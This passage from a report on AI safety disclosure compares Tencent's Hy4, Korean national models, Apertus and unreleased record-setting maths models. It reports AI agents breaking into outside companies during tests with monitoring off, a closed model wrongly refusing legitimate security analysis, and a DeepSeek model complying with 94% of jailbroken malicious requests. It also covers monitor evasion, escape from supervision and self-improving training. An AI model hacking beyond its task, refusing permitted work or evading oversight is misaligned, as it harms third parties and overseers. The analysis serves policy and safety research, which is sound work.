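Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, began 2026 with a similar emphasis on size and scores but published a system card before the end of the year. On August 28, Tencent (2026) released a preview of its Hy4 model, which has 770 billion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and ranked it in the top tier of open-source models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, pointed out how quickly Tencent's models were growing. Hy4 was 2.6 times as large as July's Hy3, which had 295 billion parameters.

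Tencent's model card, *Hy4 Preview*, describes a blind test in which 163 of the company's own experts compared answers to 203 engineering tasks. A copy of the card that another user posted, AMAImedia's *Hy4 preview*, has sections on benchmarks and known limitations but none on safety. Anyone could already download the preview, so Tencent could not withdraw it if someone later found a dangerous ability.

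Tencent also advertised that the preview had helped to develop itself. The model proposed changes to its training, ran experiments and used the results to choose the next ones, and it made its own software process 31.8% more text in the same time. Tencent called this an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better one. Google treats the same ability as a risk and tested Gemini 4 Argon for it, whereas Tencent presented it as a selling point, much as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's hacking score.

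The full version of Hy4 followed on November 4. In its launch statement, Tencent said the model now ranked among the world's leading open-source models and promised the parameters and system cards "in the coming days". It also reported a test in which 213 finance professionals, 153 of them from outside the company, judged models on 579 tasks. Hy4 scored 3.04, just ahead of a DeepSeek model at 2.97, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both scored 2.68.

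Tencent had chosen a class in which it came first. On a broader ranking that Arena published the same day, Hy4 was 14th in the world and second among Chinese models, according to *Hy4发布，我们让它写了份腾讯研报* (李, 2026), a report for the technology site DoNews. But Tencent acknowledged that Hy4 was still well behind the best closed models, especially on the hardest of its internal tests in mathematics and long programming tasks, according to *腾讯Hy4开眼了！* (2026), a launch-day report by the technology site 智东西.

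Customers could use Hy4 immediately through Tencent's cloud service and its office assistant, WorkBuddy. DoNews' *腾讯Hy4*, a dated list of stories, records that heavy demand forced limits on use within two days and that Tencent responded by expanding WorkBuddy's capacity tenfold. On November 18 the company released the parameters of Hy4 flash, a smaller and much cheaper version. It published Hy4's system card on November 20, together with the main model's parameters.

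The card was therefore available when people could first download the model, but 16 days after customers could use it online. 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), a report from the Phoenix news site, says that Tencent described the card as continuing its practice of publishing safety evaluations alongside its models. That is hard to reconcile with the preview, which had the same number of parameters and which people had already been downloading for 84 days.

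A delay of 16 days is about what one would expect if a company launched early for fear of losing a record and then finished the paperwork. A more ordinary possibility is that Tencent scheduled the card for the day it released the parameters. That timing would be sensible if the company had to choose, because it can add filters to an online service at any time but can't control a downloaded copy. Publishing the card a week before the parameters would have been better still, because outsiders could have raised objections while Tencent could still act on them.

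凤凰网 reports that the card covers Tencent's test methods, the results and the known risks, so it supplies at least two of the six safety-relevant details missing from the preview's card. Tencent had described part of a third, the training data, at launch. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company limited the cybersecurity material in the data to make the model less useful for cyberattacks and harmful biological research. Tencent said it had trained Hy4 on defensive security data.

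Limiting the training data is a sensible safeguard for an open-weight model. If a model has learned how to attack a network but also learned to refuse, anyone who downloads it can often train the refusal away with modest computing power. If the model never learned much about attacks, the attacker has to find the material and train the model on it. The choice of data matters most for Hy4's base version, which Tencent also released on November 20, because developers usually teach refusals at a later stage of training. To judge how well the safeguard works, readers need a measurement of Hy4's hacking ability without refusals, and ideally the same measurement for a model trained on unrestricted data.

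### What Chinese testers add

Outside testers can supply some of the safety results that developers do not publish, and several Chinese institutions run such tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy linked to the industry ministry, has tested many Chinese models but mostly publishes the results without naming the models. Readers can therefore learn how common a weakness is in the industry, but usually not which models have it.

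In July 2026, Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) that the authorities had started building a state-led benchmark for AI safety. It will cover problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). If the authorities published scores by name, Chinese companies could start competing on safety, since a national ranking would be as easy to quote as a parameter count, but anonymous scores would not give them that incentive.

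The same month, a data company and researchers at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics published a test of how safely language models from around the world answer specialised questions in science and technology. The state news agency Xinhua (新华网) reported in *大语言模型“安全体检”报告为AI治理提供参考* (2026) that some of the models still had several kinds of safety problem in certain contexts.

The most ambitious Chinese tests come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) assess leading models for hacking, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers without permission. American companies test for similar dangers. The laboratory's earlier work also covered biological and chemical risks. It defined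 "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings, so its researchers can compare models from different companies by one standard.

However, the laboratory tests models after their release, and it cannot delay a launch or see what a company found during development. Its work shows that Chinese researchers know how to run dangerous-capability evaluations, so a lack of expertise is a less convincing excuse for companies as large as Alibaba or Tencent.

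The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as pivotal for the country's governance of advanced AI, but says it faces substantial domestic challenges. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. DeepSeek released V3 the same month without publishing safety tests, so signing had little immediate effect on what it disclosed.

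### American tests of Chinese models

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) names the models it tests. According to an article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. It found serious security weaknesses. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, such as hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, while comparable American models refused nearly all of these requests.

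In September 2025, CAISI reported its tests of a version of R1 from that May. When testers used a common trick for getting round a model's rules, R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. In a *Nature* paper two weeks earlier, DeepSeek had rated R1's safety as similar to GPT-4o's.

These findings are less contradictory than they look. DeepSeek compared R1 with an American model from May 2024, whereas CAISI used newer ones, including GPT-5. DeepSeek's moderate rating was for ordinary requests, and the company acknowledged in its paper that tricks could defeat the model. It also relied partly on filters around its online service that do not come with a downloaded copy. A reader who had only DeepSeek's rating would have thought R1 much harder to misuse than it was.

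Chinese developers have reasonable grounds to object to American tests. CAISI belongs to the same department that restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it is not a neutral judge. It also measures how far models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, which may matter to an American buyer but has little to do with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Combining these results with those on safety makes both easier to dismiss as politics.

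But the models' openness weakens this objection, because anyone with enough computing power, including a Chinese university that suspects bias, can download the same version of R1 and repeat CAISI's tests. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's or Anthropic's results this way. Even when an open-weight developer publishes no safety tests, outsiders can run their own, although the results come weeks or months after launch.

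A high refusal rate can also be a drawback. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to another article in Just Security, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model refused because its safeguards misclassified the request as a hacking attempt. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own computers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. A test that counts only refusals of malicious requests would not detect this failure, so a fair comparison should also report how often each model refuses legitimate security work.

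The break-in also supports a broader Chinese objection to American claims of greater safety. OpenAI publishes some of the longest safety documents in the industry, and its agents still attacked another company. Outsiders can learn about risks from detailed disclosure, but disclosure alone does not control those risks. A company that publishes little may be careful in private, but users of Chinese models have to trust that the developers are.

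The 3.6% figure from SemiAnalysis measures only what companies publish. China's mandatory filings and Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests are evidence of safety work that it leaves out. The figure could easily become a favourite statistic for American opponents of regulation, who often argue that China ignores AI safety and will never slow down. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode that its host made after a two-week visit, tries to rebut that argument by comparing the two countries' safeguards, rules and research institutions.

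## What do developers in South Korea, the Gulf, India, Russia and Europe publish?

Several governments support national model programmes, which develop large AI models so that their countries depend less on American and Chinese companies. Officials often call this goal "sovereign AI". South Korea's programme is the most useful for studying records, because the government scores the competing models, eliminates teams and gives the remaining teams more computing power. Sarvam in India, Sber in Russia and Mistral in France answer to other governments and customers, so Korean practice is a poor guide to what those companies publish.

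### How the South Korean contest works

South Korea announced its contest in June 2025. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, report that 15 groups of companies applied and five won support: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. The government lent chips to three of them, spent about $45 million on training data for the contest and set aside about $350 million in all. It planned to score the teams out of 100 points roughly every six months until two remained.

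| Part of the score | Round one, January 2026 | Round two, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International benchmarks | 30 points, from 13 shared tests and five that compare each model with a foreign one | 25 points, from the Artificial Analysis index |
| Korean government benchmark | 10 points | 15 points |
| Ten outside experts | 35 points | 35 points |
| Users | 25 points, from 49 professionals | 15 points from 49 professionals and 10 from 185 members of the public |

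Safety earns only a few points on the Korean benchmark. According to Digital Today, the first round covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability and safety, and the country's AI Safety Institute helped with the last two. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) lists seven areas for the second round, again including safety. If the areas counted equally, safety was worth two points in the first round and just over two in the second. Help with weapons or cyberattacks was not a separate area, though some of the safety questions may have covered it.

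The Korean benchmark also did little to separate the four teams. SK Telecom came first in round two with 13.4 points out of 15, and the average was 13.05, so the last team must have had at least 12. The Artificial Analysis index separated them much more. The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026) gives scores of 47 for Motif, a start-up that joined after round one, and 31 for LG. The contest seems to have divided these scores by four, so the difference was worth about four points. SK Telecom could have gained at most 1.6 more points on the Korean benchmark, while even Motif missed 13 of the 25 points for the index, so a team with a month left would probably work on the index.

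Documentation matters more than these numbers show. In round one, the experts read each team's technical report and training logs, partly to check that the team had trained its own model. Naver cleared the benchmark stage, but the ministry eliminated it for failing this test of independence. According to Kan and colleagues, Naver's model used components from Alibaba's Qwen to process images and sound. Korean teams therefore have a much stronger reason to publish how they trained their models than to publish how they tested them for danger.

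### A target that moves

The contest's official target is 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The government calculated that a Korean model needed to score more than 57 on the Artificial Analysis index to reach this target in August, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026). The best Korean score was Motif's 47, compared with 61 for GPT-5.6 and 62 for Claude Fable 5.

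A relative target puts pressure on a team even if no Korean rival is close. If the leading score rises from 60 to 66 in six months, the target rises from 57 to about 63, and a team that spent those months improving its safety tests instead of its score would be about six points further from it. The state's target therefore discourages delay, much as the risk of losing a record to a rival does for companies.

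But the government considers more than the index score. Motif came first on the index in round two but was eliminated because it did worse with the experts and users. Kan and colleagues call this decision baffling. They complain that the user tests were not blind, which may have helped famous companies, and that criteria such as "future plans" were vague. They also report that Motif had fewer than 30 staff and spent about $15 million on computing for its model, including experiments. Their criticism of the method is fair, although a country might reasonably prefer a model that people find useful to one that does well on an index.

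The ministry at first did not name the top company in each part of round two. Money Today reports that officials thought naming the leaders in round one had brought those companies more recognition than their scores deserved and risked stigmatising the others. After critics demanded transparency about a publicly funded project, the ministry released the top scores two days later but still withheld the totals.

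Officials are also considering replacing the contest with support for a single large model that could compete with the world's best. That would bring the programme closer to a pure race for performance. For now, they plan to choose two finalists around the end of the year.

### SK Telecom and LG under the same rules

SK Telecom and LG AI Research competed in both rounds, so their documents show how much two companies can differ under the same rules. The table applies the six-item checklist to three of their models. The first two columns cover technical reports, and the third covers the launch announcement and model card for LG's later model.

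| Detail | SK Telecom A.X K1 | LG K-EXAONE | LG K-EXAONE 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-test results | None | Two tests of harmful answers | Two tests of harmful answers |
| Test methods | None for safety | Detailed for LG's own test | Left to a technical report |
| Outside testers | None named | None named | None named |
| Safeguards and their effect | Anonymised data, effect not measured | Safety training, effect not measured separately | None described |
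| Training data | Amount and share of each category | Amount, languages and general methods | Languages and cut-off date |
| Training compute | About 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations planned | 1.52 × 10²⁴ operations | Not given |

SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Naver's record-setting HyperCLOVA of 2021. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) presents the model as part of a strategic effort to build sovereign AI and describes its training in detail, including how the company had to expand from 1,024 chips to 1,536 when training ran slower than planned. SK Telecom tested the model in seven categories, none of them safety. The report's list of limitations covers computing power, time and the model's inability to handle images, but not misuse.

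Yet in round one SK Telecom scored 9.2 out of 10 on the Korean benchmark, which included safety, and tied with LG for the highest score. That is a combined score, so A.X K1 could still have done badly on the safety questions, but it makes embarrassment a less likely reason for the silence. A lack of time may be a better explanation. SK Telecom built the model in about four months, and the main stage of training took 73 days, which left roughly seven weeks for everything else.

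LG faced the same deadline and did publish safety results. The *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) gives the 236-billion-parameter model's scores on WildJailbreak, a public test that uses tricks to draw out harmful answers, and on KGC-Safety, LG's own test. LG then won round one with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). LG tested for safety under the deadline and still came first, so the difference between the two reports must come at least partly from the companies themselves.

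SK Telecom disclosed more about data with its next model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) names the main public datasets and explains that the company replaced email addresses and phone numbers in its own data with placeholders. It also lists safety among the goals of the model's later training.

SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, a third more than A.X K1, but both models use 33 billion for each token. The company trained A.X K2 on about 8.5 trillion tokens, down from 10 trillion for A.X K1. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, so A.X K2 took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about 15% fewer than A.X K1's 2.0 × 10²⁴. Readers can estimate this only because SK Telecom published the parameter and token counts.

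### When safety becomes a score

LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 on July 31, 2026. In its announcement, LG AI Research called the 750-billion-parameter model the largest foundation model developed in Korea. It also reported that the model averaged 94.6 on two safety tests, compared with 89.0 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, 71.3 for GLM-5.1 from Z.ai and 65.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The announcement is an example of a lab publishing safety results while claiming a size record.

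LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 held the size record but came last of the four Korean models on the index, behind models from Motif and Upstage that were less than half as large. Safety was one of the areas where LG could still claim to lead, so it had an ordinary commercial reason to advertise its safety results.

A company that reports safety as a score can choose the test that suits it. On WildJailbreak, LG's first K-EXAONE scored 89.9 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 98.2. On KGC-Safety, LG's own test, K-EXAONE scored 96.1 and gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5. LG reported both comparisons, but used only KGC-Safety in the chart that opens the technical report. The announcement for K-EXAONE 2.0 and the model card, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, give no WildJailbreak score. They report results on KGC-Safety and ROK-Fortress, a test about geopolitically sensitive subjects, and compare the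 model only with Chinese rivals and its predecessor.

KGC-Safety is still a serious piece of work. LG wrote ten questions for each of 226 kinds of harm, in six languages, and disguised a fifth of them using tricks an attacker might try. An OpenAI model then judged each answer safe or unsafe by written criteria. LG's technical report explains this method, so readers can see what the score means. One example question treats North Korean defectors as if they were not citizens, a local prejudice that an American developer might never test for.

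About a quarter of the test's questions concern Korean sensitivities, such as territorial disputes and propaganda that breaks the country's National Security Act, so the total score mixes protection from harm with agreement with national law and policy. American testers created a similar problem when they counted how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions. The test has also become too easy for LG's models. K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 99.8, failing about five of 2,260 questions, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. The model might still fail more often against a determined attacker.

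LG made outside testing easier by releasing the new K-EXAONE under the standard Apache 2.0 licence. Unlike the first model's licence, it does not forbid users to reverse-engineer the model or bypass its technical protections, a ban that might have deterred cautious safety researchers.

### Apertus and K2 Think

Some national models compete on openness and compliance rather than size. Apertus comes from Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In the subtitle of their technical report, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe the models as "open and compliant" and intended for the world's languages. The team released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. It also released the training code and a way for outsiders to rebuild the training dataset, which even DeepSeek does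 not offer.

Training Apertus took an estimated four times as much computation as training LG's K-EXAONE, although Apertus has 70 billion parameters and K-EXAONE has 236 billion. Unlike K-EXAONE, Apertus uses all of its parameters for each token, and the Swiss team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The team had therefore completed a large training run, and it chose to advertise the model's openness.

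The publicly funded team behind Apertus put openness in its paper's title, which is some evidence that openness can bring prestige. But Apertus had no realistic chance of ranking first among all models. Its makers also had little to lose by being open, because university researchers build their careers on work that others can inspect and reuse, and they don't need to protect a product from imitators. Apertus therefore doesn't show that a company competing for the top of a leaderboard would make the same choice.

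Apertus is perhaps better described as competing in a different class, that of models with open data as well as open parameters. Developers must disclose their data to enter that class. The Korean contest's rules also favour disclosure about training, because teams must prove that they trained their own models. Neither set of rules requires teams to publish dangerous-capability results, and open training data is no substitute for those results.

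The United Arab Emirates has tried both approaches. Its Falcon 180B was slightly larger than GPT-3, whereas *K2-Think* (2025) describes its system in the title as "parameter-efficient", meaning it does well for its size. The developers built K2 Think on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which would have disqualified it in South Korea. The safety of such a model depends partly on data and training choices made elsewhere, so it is useful to check what the country's developers actually trained when reading a national announcement.

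### Do models behind the leaders need the same tests?

Developers of national models could object that they do not need the long dangerous-capability evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Those evaluations test whether a model would help someone do more harm than they already could, and a stronger model is usually available. For example, LG reports that K-EXAONE 2.0 scores 43.8 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 64.0. DeepSeek's model also did much worse on ROK-Fortress, scoring 47.6 to K-EXAONE's 89.5. A criminal looking for an open-weight model to help with hacking would therefore have little reason to pick LG's.

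I think this objection is largely right about cost.

A start-up with 30 people cannot produce a 200-page system card, and most of the work would only confirm that its model is weaker than others already in use. It could instead publish a short comparison with a stronger model that someone has already tested, using a few hacking and biology tasks. Google does something similar when it cites tests of its stronger models as evidence about its smaller ones, although that inference is more reliable because models from the same company share data and methods.

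The objection is weaker as a reason to publish nothing. A model with a low average score can still be strong in one area. A.X K1, for example, trailed DeepSeek-V3.1 on most tests of general knowledge but beat it on a hard mathematics contest. South Korea also aims to catch up, with a stated goal of reaching 95% of the leaders' performance. A team that succeeds will need tests it has had no practice in running.

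Other items on the checklist matter just as much for a weaker model. Governments plan to use national models in public services, where ordinary mistakes and biased answers can do harm even if nobody attacks the system. LG says South Korea's interior ministry has chosen another of its models, EXAONE 4.5, to analyse more than 39,000 public safety reports a day. SK Telecom has applied its models to defence. Officials who buy such systems need to know how the developer tested them in Korean, what safeguards they have and how often those safeguards fail.

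Training data matters because a national contest gives teams a reason to train for the test. During round two, some people in the industry suspected that one team had raised its index score artificially. The Asia Business Daily reports that the ministry consulted the organisation behind the index and found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Outsiders can't check that finding unless the team publishes enough about its data.

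Training compute is the easiest item to disclose, and a developer can use it to support a claim that its model needs lighter treatment. LG reported using 1.52 × 10²⁴ operations to train the first K-EXAONE, less than a sixth of the 10²⁵ at which European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. LG did not disclose the training compute for K-EXAONE 2.0, a model three times as large, in its announcement or model card.

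## What is disclosed when an unreleased model sets the record?

The models discussed so far all reached customers, except GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, so readers could reasonably ask for their safety documents. A company can also set a record with an internal model, which only its own staff use. The company gets publicity, but no system card is due because it has released nothing. The White House commitments of 2023, for example, cover only public releases.

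A company that sets a record with an unreleased model can also announce it immediately, rather than risk losing the record while it finishes a safety report. It can write the report before the launch, if there is one. Records by internal models have become more common since 2025. This is consistent with companies responding to that incentive, but it would probably have happened anyway, because a company's newest model is usually its strongest and staff can use it before anyone else can.

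### From olympiad problems to open problems

The practice became prominent in July 2025 with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On July 19, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on social media that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. He said that the model had worked within the contest's time limits, without tools or the internet, and that three former medallists had graded its answers, which OpenAI published. He added that OpenAI would not release a model this good at mathematics for several months, and he gave no safety results.

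Two days later, Google announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, whose answers the olympiad's coordinators had graded. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that Google had waited because the organisers wanted independent experts to check the results first and the students to get their share of attention. On August 1, Google released a faster, weaker version of Deep Think to subscribers and published a model card for that version. The card did not cover the version that had won gold, and Google had published no safety document when it announced that result.

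By autumn 2026, companies were using internal models on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. OpenAI's model proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time.

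Anthropic followed on December 2 with a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), an article on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The problem asks whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. An internal Claude model found an operation that does not.

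In papers dated two days later, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that if one can turn a four-dimensional space into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere by stretching and bending it freely, one can also do so smoothly. An internal OpenAI model found counterexamples.

| Detail | OpenAI, olympiad, July 2025 | OpenAI, Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Anthropic, invariant subspaces, December 2026 | OpenAI, Poincaré, December 2026 |
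|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Answers to five problems | Paper and computer-checked proof | Five-page paper and computer-checked proof | Six papers and a computer-checked proof of the main result |
| Model | Experimental, no name | Internal, "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra | Internal version of Claude | Internal, no name |
| Compute | Not given | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | None known | None known |
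| Safety tests | None | No system card linked beside the proof | None known | None known |
| Conditions | Contest time limits, no tools or internet | Dates and length of the run | Staff confirmed the argument | None known |

The figures for Navier–Stokes are the most complete. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives the number of agents and hours. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), which relays a newsletter, adds OpenAI's estimate that the computing cost millions of dollars. If every agent ran the whole time, they worked a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century. But these figures describe the search for the proof, and readers can't use them to work out how much computing power went into training the model.

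### What a checked proof establishes

Companies disclose much more about these proofs than about the models. OpenAI wrote its computer-checked proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of an argument. Anyone who runs the checker can confirm the result without trusting OpenAI or knowing anything about the model.

OpenAI was also fairly open about the limits of its Poincaré release. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes that one counterexample exists, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many. The six papers run to about 465 pages. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, reports that OpenAI called them unpolished research material and warned that parts without a Lean version might contain problems.

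Outsiders could start work on those parts at once. The mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop the method behind one of OpenAI's two proofs. The day after the date on the papers, Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, pointed out that only the other proof had a Lean version and set up a public project to write the missing version.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check how the model behaves, because they cannot run it. The proof doesn't show this either, since it would be just as correct if the model had tried to escape from its test environment while producing it.

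### A week in September

The Navier–Stokes result is also unusually good evidence of a race. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the timing in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. On September 1, the company heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. The rumours and a sudden improvement in its internal model encouraged it to set the model to work on all the open prize problems. The agents had their solution by September 5, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. OpenAI published everything three days later.

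The rumours seem to have started with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had spent almost a year on the problem and made a breakthrough in August. They hurriedly published their results on September 7. By OpenAI's account, then, news of other people's progress helped decide when it started. But no system card was due, so the race cannot have made OpenAI skip one, and the company offered to wait until Buckmaster had published.

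Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them and got no answer. According to *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), a report in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, OpenAI denied that the model had looked at his work but acknowledged that it could not completely rule out an indirect effect of user data on training.

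This is close to the problem of train-test overlap. The proof is valid whatever the model was trained on, but the record is a claim about what the model can do, and it would be less impressive if the model had learned from drafts that took a similar approach.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems but object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, which they consider harmful to mathematics.

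They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing, simplifying and teaching to students. The solution was a "tool and proxy" for understanding. A company that only wants the solution can stop once it has it, much like Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor, who gives up careful work once the homeowner pays for punctuality.

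The medallists also complain that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, identify the new methods or cite earlier work. They are therefore accusing the race of reducing disclosure of mathematical ideas, but they do not ask companies to publish safety tests of the models.

Stanislav Smirnov, one of the 25, told 中国新闻周刊 that he could see why companies use mathematics this way, since their models have become so strong that good tests are hard to find. He compared AI to an excavator at an archaeological site. It digs faster than people with hand tools, but it may destroy what they would have saved.

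More than 7,200 people had signed the letter by September 16, but Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, did not. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. But he writes that many mathematicians care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that, and he did not want to tell them they were wrong. He also discloses that OpenAI gives him free and early access to some models but has never paid him.

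Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two less sympathetic replies. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on human proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and that they can study a machine's proof the same way. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, thinks it is naive to expect companies to share mathematicians' goals. He asks why the medallists did not criticise universities, which have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. This is a fair point, since the practice of rewarding easily counted results is older than AI companies.

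The race may also make people outside the companies more secretive. *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026) describes the worry that a lab could spot a promising approach and spend tens of millions of dollars to finish the proof first. Mathematicians who fear this have a reason to stop sharing unfinished work and to keep it out of AI tools.

### What researchers want companies to disclose

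Mathematicians can study a proof without knowing how the company controls the model that found it, but regulators and the public need to know more. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions about models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, producing training data or testing other models. The list covers these models even if the public can also use them, but it would not cover a model that only proved theorems. Charnock and colleagues expect, however, that unreleased models will very likely do sensitive work as well.

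The questions cover the model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, and the company's rules for staff. They include how long the model works without human direction, whether the company has checked if the model can fool its monitoring systems, and who has access. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement partly answers one question, how the internal model compares with public ones, by describing it as significantly more capable than Astra.

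Charnock and colleagues want companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because a card appears only when the company releases something. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted testers would get the details. Some laws already require reports on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that California's law and the European Union's code of practice don't specify what companies should tell the public.

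They identify four questions that they think companies could answer with little burden or risk. The table compares these with the examples they give of what OpenAI and Anthropic had published by about May 2026.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how does it respond? | An account of how it monitors internal coding agents and which teams handle problems | A commitment to keep central logs that reveal worrying behaviour |
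| How do internal models differ from public ones? | A rule that its safety framework covers much more capable internal agents | Benchmark scores and hacking results for Mythos Preview before its release |
| What safeguards are in place? | Monitoring of internal coding agents | A 24-hour period of alignment tests before wide internal use of Mythos Preview |
| How many changes to the training process does a human expert review? | No example | No example |

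Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is the best evidence that a company can report on a model before releasing it. Anthropic also disclosed that staff who used the model became four times as productive on average. That figure is useful to anyone tracking how fast AI research is speeding up, but it is also good advertising. Neither company appears to have published the share of training changes that a human reviews, perhaps because a low share would be much less flattering.

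Outsiders also need a way to check what companies report. A researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In May, METR published a wider assessment, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little reason to mislead, because their published statements could be used against them later. I find this too optimistic, because a false statement is risky only if someone outside eventually sees the evidence, and the company controls nearly all the evidence about an internal model.

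### The case for withholding

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private. As with public models, security justifies withholding the details of safeguards, and an internal model might itself use those details to escape supervision. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals may speed up their own research. These risks are reasons to give the details only to regulators and independent testers, but not to hide whether the company monitors its internal models.

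Testing may also be unfinished. Developers can keep training an internal model while staff use it, so last month's test results may no longer describe it. This possibility justifies waiting to publish a full system card. But a company that runs thousands of agents for several days has already decided that doing so is safe enough, and it could publish the tests behind that decision, with their dates.

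Several incidents in 2026 are strong evidence against the other argument, that the public faces no danger from a model it cannot use. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into two outside companies from an internal test, and that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's testing. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

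Testers sometimes have to switch off safeguards, as in the tests of dangerous skills that Bowen and colleagues recommend. The barriers around the test then become the main protection for everyone else, and a system card for the public product doesn't describe them. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that companies' published evaluations may not have represented where their models were used.

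Charnock and colleagues propose that reports on internal use include public models. A good reason to do so is that the same model can be much more dangerous inside the company than in the version customers get. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of incidents involving their models, but only after the models had entered other companies' systems.

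## Does competition lower disclosure across the industry, or raise it?

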